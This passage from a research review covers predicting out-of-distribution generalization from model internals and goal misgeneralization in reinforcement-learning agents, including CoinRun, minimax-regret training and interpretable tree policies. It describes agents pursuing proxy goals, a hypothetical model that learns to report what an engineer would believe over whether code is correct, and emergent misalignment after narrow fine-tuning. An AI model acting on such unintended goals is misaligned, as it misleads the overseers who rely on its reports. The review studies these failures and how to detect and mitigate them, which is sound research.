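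*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten forecasting methods, most of which rely on the models' outputs, on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods did well on artificially corrupted images, which earlier papers had mainly used, but they generally failed on natural shifts such as new camera locations or artistic styles. This leaves room for improvement by methods that use a model's internal structure.

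### Which rule did the model learn?

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well. A model could check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal, or that the parentheses are properly nested. Only the test strings separate the rules:

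| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
|)) | No | No | Training |
|)( | Yes | No | Test |

All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so their accuracy there doesn't indicate which rule each one learned. On the test strings, some models accepted everything and others rejected nearly everything.

Li and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much information it takes from each position in the text. In the string `())(`, the number of opening minus closing parentheses runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so the third symbol breaks the nesting by taking the count below zero. In some models, a head gave every such symbol more attention than any other symbol, or gave every such symbol less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of symbol this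 way in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the test strings. However, about a third of the models that rejected most test strings had no such head. The researchers also tried to predict which models followed the nesting rule when those models had played no part in fitting the predictor. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

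| Predictor | Randomly chosen new models | Models with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Fifteen attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knows how similar models behaved on unseen data can predict a new model's behaviour from its training settings, without examining its internals. The internals help when the settings are new. The attention statistics, such as the largest weight in each head, don't measure nesting, but they predicted behaviour slightly better than the human-readable pattern did.

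The team then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. This made some models worse at rejecting the test strings, as expected if their heads helped to apply the nesting rule. But models with one type of hierarchical head got better, so those heads had been interfering with the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it.

This result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. A forecaster would have only familiar strings, and when Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on those, removing either main type tended to lower test accuracy. The same removals lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so an experiment on familiar data alone would have suggested that these attention patterns hardly matter.

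A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that has learned the right rule moves "does" to the front, while one that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb moves "doesn't". The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their settings could not predict the outcome. An attention head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the attention statistics, but removing these heads had almost no effect.

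These predictors are easy to understand and need no samples from the new distribution, but the researchers knew both candidate rules in advance and designed the search for heads around one of them. Even so, 18 one-layer models followed an unexpected third rule on the test strings, accepting any that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have given many wrong answers there.

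### Geometry that nobody can read

Chou and colleagues use measures that require no guess about the rule. In the last layer before a classifier's output, the images of each class form a cloud of points. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads, with more weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the network squeezes the clouds more than it needs to. These are related by

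N = PD / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes and R measures the spread of each cloud relative to its centre. N is the number of dimensions that a random projection must keep for a linear readout to have an even chance of separating the classes. With two classes, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 8 reduces N from 11.1 to 8.9.

A lower dimension thus makes the original classes easier to separate, but it predicted worse results on new ones. The researchers trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, froze them, and trained new linear readouts for the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks with higher D and Ψ did better on the new classes. Accuracy on the original classes and sparse activity were both weak, inconsistent predictors. One proposed explanation is that a network with small, flat clouds has kept only the variation that its original classes required, but this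 idea still lacks a developed theory.

They then applied the two measures to 20 pretrained ImageNet architectures, each available with two sets of weights. The second set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. In the published results, the measures favoured one set for 14 architectures, and the researchers compared both sets on nine other image datasets. The favoured set won 92 of the 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy picks the winner in about 32% of the same comparisons. The paper gives 37%, but that figure seems to include all 20 architectures.

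However, the measures favoured the first set of weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing the first set, without measuring anything, would have been correct in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). Eight of the architectures also come from one family, so the results are far from independent. The measures failed on the largest vision transformers, with one correct prediction out of nine for ViT-H and four out of nine for ViT-L.

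The forecasts require only familiar images labelled by class, but they apply to a particular kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues tested networks on corrupted images of the original classes, ordinary test accuracy best predicted their performance.

### Comparing circuits across domains

A circuit is the small set of units and connections that produces a particular behaviour. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extract a circuit for each class in each of several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. If a network recognises dogs the same way in both domains, its two dog circuits should be similar to each other and different from its horse circuits.

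The Circuit Alignment Score is based on the similarity, from 0 to 1, between each circuit in one domain and each circuit in another. It is the average similarity of same-class pairs minus the average similarity of different-class pairs. Suppose the two dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8 and the two horse circuits 0.7, while the two dog-horse pairs have 0.3 and 0.4. The score is then 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40.

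The researchers trained 48 image classifiers, combining four architectures, four training objectives and three regularisation settings. They computed each model's score from its training domains and then measured its accuracy on a domain left out of training. The table shows the rank correlation between forecast and accuracy, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order:

| Predictor | New images needed? | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
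|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | No | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on familiar domains | No | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between models | Yes | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Average thresholded confidence | Yes | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | No | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The circuit score clearly beats the low-compute baseline on all three datasets. The models range from a simple fully connected network to a vision transformer, which makes them easier to rank than a set of similar models, but the correlation stayed at 0.89 or higher when the researchers fixed either the architecture or the training objective.

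In this pool, though, models from ordinary training had the lowest scores and accuracy, and those trained with invariant risk minimization had the highest. This is puzzling because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no consistent advantage for that method under equal conditions. I would want to see the result repeated on a pool without this pattern before relying on the exact figures.

The method also requires several training domains. With only one, the score's correlation with accuracy was between 0.39 and 0.52. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the chance of ranking two models differently from their true average scores falls at least as fast as 1/M, where M is the number of sampled domains. They assume, rather than prove, that models with higher scores are more accurate on new domains, and they check this assumption on the same 48 models.

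The paper proves that a perfectly accurate model must keep its circuits similar across domains. But the proof assumes that, for every class, some image could occur in both domains, which is doubtful for photographs and sketches. The proof also doesn't show that a model with similar circuits is accurate.

A person could trace the circuits, at least in part, but the forecast uses only their similarity. The similarities for individual classes are more informative than the overall score. For example, they indicated that the model was likely to confuse dogs and horses.

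### Arithmetic in words

Researchers can test the same idea on language models by changing how a problem is written. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

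To find a circuit, the researchers paired each problem with its opposite, such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". They estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the first problem over its answer to the second. The top 1% of units formed the circuit. The method uses the model's own answers, so it needs no answer key and works even when those answers are wrong.

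The overlap between two circuits is the number of units they share divided by the number of units in at least one of them. If each circuit had 1,000 units, an overlap of 0.145 would mean about 253 shared units. The average overlap with the digits circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Across models, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though the Italian correlation was not statistically significant. There were only 13 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so some of the correlation may reflect general ability.

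The predictions for individual problems are more interesting because they compare the same model's results on different problems. The method is better at predicting failure than success. When a model barely used its digit circuit on a problem written in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. It was more likely to be right when it did use the circuit, but it still often failed.

In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, a simple measure of uncertainty, predicted correctness better than use of the circuit did. Entropy explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, compared with 11.0% for circuit use. The gap was larger in Spanish (20.4% compared with 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% compared with 6.0%). Circuit use did add information that entropy lacked, and it matched or beat probes trained on labelled problems written in digits.

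The method measures whether two formats use the same units, but it does not identify what calculation those units perform. It also needs unlabelled problems in the new format and a familiar format that the model has mastered. Circuits located using digit problems that the models could not solve did not predict success in other formats. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why overlap predicts accuracy or when it should stop doing so.

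### Legibility and failed forecasts

| Study | Predictive structure | Legible? | New inputs needed? | Compared with simple predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Attention that tracks the rule | Yes | No | Better than training settings only when those are new |
| Chou and colleagues | Shape of class clouds | No | No | Better than accuracy for new classes, worse for corruptions |
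| Banerjee and colleagues | Similarity of class circuits | Partly | No, but several training domains | Better than accuracy and confidence |
| de Varda and colleagues | Units shared between formats | No | Yes, unlabelled | Equal to entropy in English, worse in Spanish and Italian |

A model's internal structure can carry information about its behaviour on unfamiliar data that its accuracy on familiar data does not. There is little evidence that human-readable structure is more informative than other structure. The one study that compared a readable pattern with unreadable statistics from the same heads found no clear advantage for either. The readable pattern does provide a reason for the forecast, which helps a person judge whether the forecast should apply to a new case.

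A measure that works in one setting can also fail in another. *Neural Coherence* (2025) describes experiments on models that learn new tasks from a few examples. A measure of the models' activations had tracked performance on new tasks, but the relationship did not always hold when the researchers changed the dataset and learning algorithm. In some cases a relationship reappeared at another layer, but this is little help for forecasting because forecasters must choose the layer before they know the results.

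Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common approaches (sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention and probing) meets all three standards. Given the parentheses experiments, their claim that attention isn't predictive looks too strong, at least for small transformers. They warn more convincingly that several different geometric changes can accompany the same failure, so a correlation with one of them doesn't identify what went wrong.

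### Must the model match the mechanism exactly?

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, make the much stronger claim that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its representation is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. They require the parts and operations of the representation to correspond to those of the mechanism, so that the two agree on every permitted input and not just on a sample where training has produced agreement.

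A network of ReLU units can only compute functions made of straight pieces. If it learns x² from values between −3 and 3, it continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6. It can learn |x| and extrapolate it almost perfectly, because |x| consists of two straight pieces. The training data must also include every bend, so a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth cannot continue the pattern.

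A network's design can be used to forecast where it will fail, because a prediction is subject to the limits of every fitted component that contributes to it. Suppose a network first computes a point's distance from the centre exactly, then uses a fitted component to turn that distance into an answer. It should handle new angles but not new distances. In a test with the target 1/r², where r is the distance, such networks had an average error of 0.049 on familiar data, 0.046 at new angles and 4.88 at new distances. Ordinary networks had an error of 2.42 at the new distances. This kind of forecast is easy to understand and needs no new data, but it works because a designer built the known structure into the network.

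The criterion is too strict as a test of generalization in the usual sense. Only three of the 270 parentheses models rejected every test string, but 28 rejected at least 90% of them. The image classifiers of Banerjee and colleagues also ranged from poor to good on new domains without being exact. Rocha and colleagues accept that partial success is possible. They discuss GraIL, a network that predicts missing links between entities and works on entities it has never seen, even though it scores each link with a fitted function.

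They also say that the criterion is not about accuracy. A continuous system would refute it only by matching the true mechanism exactly, without getting worse, under a shift chosen by an adversary. None of the four prediction studies tests this, so their correlations can't confirm or refute the strict version. The arithmetic results fit a weaker version, in which reusing the right mechanism helps. But models that used their digit circuit still made many mistakes, and that circuit was imperfect even on digits.

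One of the exactness experiments is relevant to forecasting. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on sin(x² + y²) near the centre and tested them farther out. Because sine repeats every 2π, the training data and the correct formula together determine the values at 56.3% of the distant test points. A search over formulas found the correct one and predicted those values almost perfectly. These points were on average farther from the training data than the other distant test points, even though distance is a common warning sign of error.

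Distance may still predict the networks' own errors, because the networks did about equally badly on both groups. A model can get a question wrong even when the data contain enough information to answer it. The search also succeeded only because its list of operations included the sine. Without the sine, it returned a wrong formula, although the poor fit to the training data showed that the formula was wrong.

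Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, but add a condition on the training data. They treat the choice of features, labels and model class as an assumption about how the data arise. If that assumption is correct and the training data can identify the remaining details, the error on new data vanishes. Correct features are necessary but not sufficient, consistent with the failures of readouts given the true factors. Changing the assumption can leave accuracy on familiar data almost the same, so that accuracy can't be used to check whether the assumption was right.

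## Agents: does readable structure prevent or reveal the wrong goal?

The parentheses models could fit their training data with either of two rules, and their accuracy on familiar strings didn't show which one they had learned. An agent, a system that takes a series of actions instead of giving one answer, can have the same problem with goals. Agents usually learn by reinforcement learning: they try actions and receive numerical rewards, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. The rule they learn for choosing actions is their policy. If two goals earn the same rewards throughout training, the rewards can't determine which one the policy will follow later.

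### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. The researchers changed the game so that the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They trained the agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

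Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

"Pursues a goal" only means that the behaviour looks goal-directed. To make this precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path. In one, the agent is heading for a particular square, with occasional random moves. In the other, it follows a fixed table of reactions to whatever is in front of it. They tested this method on paths they had constructed in a small grid world. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a direct path to the goal's former location, and 0.07 to a path that mostly wandered at random.

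Success rates can overstate how much an agent pursues the coin, because the coin often lies in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that kept moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference could come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

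Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. They made the end wall passable, and the agent kept going all 114 times it reached it. But the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

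Another of their experiments resembles the problem of red squares and blue hearts. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Nothing in the training levels favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method.

### Levels that tell the goals apart

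The most direct remedy is to train on some levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find them in the rest of the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this into a theory. They call the unintended goal, such as reaching the end of the level, a proxy goal. They then define two kinds of level:

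- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is ideal for the proxy goal is also ideal for the true goal.
- In a distinguishing level, some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. (The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.)

In a proxy-distinguishing shift, distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets later. In the original CoinRun experiment, α is 0 and β is close to 1.

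Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of those policies is optimal for the proxy goal after the shift but falls more than βC short on the true goal. For example, let α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.8. Always running to the end reduces the average return by at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, but by more than 0.8 after the shift.

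The proposed solution is to train the agent on the levels where its regret is highest, instead of averaging over a fixed set of levels. Regret on a level is the best possible return minus the policy's own return. A program called the adversary searches for the high-regret levels. If the agent ignores the coin, its regret is high wherever the coin is not at the end, so those levels become more common in training. A policy within ε of the best on this regret criterion is also within ε of the best possible return after any shift among the permitted levels. The proof assumes that levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are available for training, and that the reward is correct in them.

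In practice the method helps, but less dependably than the theorem implies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it in three grid worlds of 15 × 15 squares. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training on random levels failed until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of levels in two worlds and about 1% in the third. In the cheese world, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The most flexible adversary worked in all three worlds with as few as 0.001% distinguishing levels, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best return for every level. When it had to estimate those returns, it did worse than ordinary training in a world with keys and chests.

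### Why separate components do not settle the goal

These remedies change the levels, not the agent's representation. To see why a better representation would not be enough, suppose a perfect encoder gives the agent the coin's position c and the position of the level's end e as separate components. The agent aims for the point

x = ac + (1 − a)e,

where training chooses the number a. An agent with a = 1 heads for the coin, and one with a = 0 heads for the end. In every training level c = e, so x = c whatever a is, and all values of a earn the same reward.

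A penalty on the weights doesn't help. The L2 penalty, a² + (1 − a)², is smallest at a = 0.5, so if the coin is at 20 and the end at 100, an agent with that weight will head for 60. The L1 penalty is 1 for every a from 0 to 1, so it doesn't single out any value in that range. Doubling the scale of the coin component would move the L2 minimum to a = 0.8, and the agent would head for 36, but only because the units changed.

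A real policy is more complicated than this formula, but the ambiguity is the same. An encoder trained only on these levels would also have no examples of the coin and the end of the level varying separately, so it might well merge them.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of best policies under every training distribution. Suppose one goal is intended, and pursuing the other leads to very bad results on the intended goal under some other distribution. Then a training method that doesn't rule out any agent that is fully capable on the training distributions may produce one that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere.

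The result shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it will. Real training methods favor some goals over others, as the yellow gem shows, and the favored goal will sometimes be the one the designer wants. Learning how the world works doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a sufficiently robust agent has learned a causal model, but it takes the agent's goal as given, so an agent could represent coins and walls as separate things and still run for the wall.

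Friedl and colleagues apply the argument to AI systems that answer questions. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the labels. If the engineer is always right in training, the goal of reporting whether the code is correct and the goal of reporting what the engineer would believe fit the labels equally well. The two goals lead to different answers when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer's training labels contain mistakes that follow a pattern the model can learn, the second goal earns more reward, so every fully capable model will imitate the engineer.

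The impossibility result covers training methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour. It leaves open whether a method that examines or changes the agent's internal representation could do better.

### Agents with disentangled encoders

Early evidence on disentangled representations in agents was encouraging. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) trained an encoder on unlabelled images, froze it, trained a policy on top by reinforcement learning, and tested the policy in a changed environment without further training. In one task, the agent learned to collect cans and avoid hats in green rooms, and the test put those objects in pink rooms. In another, a simulated robot arm learned to reach for an object, and the tests used new camera angles and object colours or the real arm.

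Across tasks and learning algorithms, DARLA transferred a median of 2.7 times better than standard agents. It also did significantly better than the same system with an entangled encoder. When the team varied the strength of the encoder's β-VAE penalty, the correlation between disentanglement and performance in the pink rooms was 0.6.

However, a stronger penalty also makes the encoder discard more. In the arm tasks, the disentangled encoder used only 8 of its 32 components, while the entangled one used them all. The advantage could therefore come from discarding irrelevant detail rather than from separating what remained. The encoder had also seen cans and hats in pink rooms before policy training began, which makes that test similar to OOD1.

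A much larger study found no such benefit. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used the robot finger and cube described earlier. They trained 240 VAE encoders, half of them on image pairs, and 11,520 policies for reaching the cube or pushing it to a target. The encoders were trained on eight cube colours and the policies on only four.

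In the reaching task, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with success on the other four colours (OOD1). The correlation disappeared when the researchers compared encoders from which a small neural network could read the factors equally well. Disentanglement did not predict success on colours that were also new to the encoder (OOD2).

The researchers also repeated all the training with an L1 penalty on the policy's first layer. That penalty depends on the axes, so disentanglement should have had its best chance to help here. The penalty generally improved transfer, but transfer still had no clear link with disentanglement. This is stronger evidence than DARLA's correlation because it covers far more encoders and accounts for how much information each one makes available. However, all the encoders were VAEs and the tasks involved a single object.

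Policies did transfer better when small neural readouts could accurately recover the factors from their encoder's output on similarly shifted images, mainly because these encoders still gave the cube's position and rotation correctly. Choosing an encoder by this test requires a few labelled images from the new setting, but learning to reach the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computation as learning to read the factors.

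The prediction also held on the real robot. The researchers ran 960 reaching policies trained in simulation on it with a red cube, and the encoders that had scored well on photographs tended to produce the more successful policies. They then tested 50 policies with high-scoring encoders on green and blue cubes, and about 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. Adding noise to the encoder's training images also helped, as it had in the earlier study of the same robot.

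These robot experiments test whether a skill still works after a shift, not which goal the agent has learned. The cube started in random places, so no simpler goal, such as moving to a fixed spot, would have earned the same reward. An encoder that correctly locates the cube in a photograph is useful for any goal involving the cube, including an unintended one.

### Policies that people can read

Even if readable structure doesn't prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal, it may let someone notice the problem before the agent is in use. Decision trees are a natural choice for this. A tree policy reaches each action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the situation, so a person can follow every decision.

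Researchers often train a neural network and then fit a decision tree to imitate it, but the tree may behave differently from the network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains the tree directly. Its trees had about 50 nodes on average, counting both questions and final actions.

The case study uses DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. SYMPOL solved the task, but its tree showed that the agent was only avoiding lava and keeping an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then retrained it on levels with random positions, and the new tree steered around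 the lava and into the goal.

The tree had the same fault as policies that nobody could read, so its readable structure did not prevent the fault. Changing the training levels fixed it, as in CoinRun. Reading the tree gave the researchers a reason to change the levels before any test on new ones. But DistShift's designers built it to expose this kind of failure, so the researchers knew what to look for.

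An unexpected discovery in the Atari game Pong is more convincing. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces agents that make decisions in three steps. They list the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour, then compute relations between them, such as distance and speed. Finally, a decision tree uses these relations to choose an action. The agents scored at least as well as ordinary deep networks on all nine games tested.

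In Pong, the tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the ball's vertical position and the opponent's have a correlation above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, both their agent and ordinary deep networks dropped to the level of random play.

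Maps of the image regions that mattered most to the network, a common way of explaining deep networks, had missed the problem. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible. The tree was more informative because it showed how the agent used each object. It also made the problem easy to fix. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, the agent learned to play well whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

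Pong may not be a case of goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it. With the opponent hidden, the agent lost its cue and failed to do anything useful, whereas the CoinRun agent competently reached the wrong place. But the Pong agent's fault was real and previously unknown, and people found it by reading the policy.

Both examples are tiny by the standards of current AI systems. The SYMPOL agent sees a 3 × 3 patch of squares around it, and Pong has three moving objects. Delfosse and colleagues also took the objects' positions from the game's memory instead of having the agent find them on the screen. However, neural versions of their agents were mostly robust to simulated detection errors.

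Readable policies can also perform worse. In a simulated moon landing, SYMPOL averaged −57 points and an ordinary neural network averaged 241. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a thesis that includes the SYMPOL case study, Marton (2026) notes that tree-based models struggle with images and text. Current agents depend mostly on these inputs.

### Removing the features that carry the wrong cue

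For large networks, a more practical approach is to leave most of the model unreadable and remove only the features that carry an unwanted cue. In the coin example, this means deleting e. The agent then has to use c, so only a = 1 still works. A disentangled encoder makes the deletion simple, but it isn't essential. If v is the direction of the unwanted concept in the activations h, scaled to length 1, then

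h′ = h − (h·v)v

removes that direction even if it is spread over many neurons. If the direction for the coin is at right angles to v, the coin's position survives intact. If not, the operation removes part of it as well.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to classifiers built on language models. One task is to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier can therefore use either profession or gender. The paper's method, SHIFT, traces which sparse-autoencoder features influence the classifier's decisions. A person then looks at the texts that activate each feature and switches off the features they judge irrelevant to the task. This improved the classifier's generalization without any labelled examples of female professors or male nurses.

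SHIFT removes only the chosen features, so unlike the SAE probes that did poorly under distribution shift, it keeps the information that the autoencoder misses. But that information may also include the unwanted cue. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) traced the same kind of circuit in a biography classifier based on Pythia-70M. Its circuits include error terms, which affect the classifier's decision but which the SAE features don't capture. A person who reads only the features would miss any gender information in the error terms.

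Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes the unwanted directions during training instead of afterwards. While the model learns a new task, the method projects those directions out of its activations, so the model can't improve by relying on them. One of the paper's three tasks involved emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced such answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was learning.

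Both methods avoid the impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues because, besides the model's behaviour, they use the judgement of whoever decides which concepts are unwanted. Gender is an easy case, since people know it shouldn't determine a profession. Pong is harder because a good human player would watch both the ball and the opponent's paddle, so someone had to realise that the paddle was a substitute for the ball.

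People can also choose between whole goals instead of features. Armstrong and colleagues let their CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no rewards. Their algorithm, ACE, then produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the training levels, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at a typical image for each.

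After further training with the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without a human choosing between them, got it in 65.42%. ACE is a proprietary algorithm owned by the company Aligned AI, so the result is hard for others to check. The method also needed images from levels where the coin was not at the end, because the two candidates agree on all the training levels.
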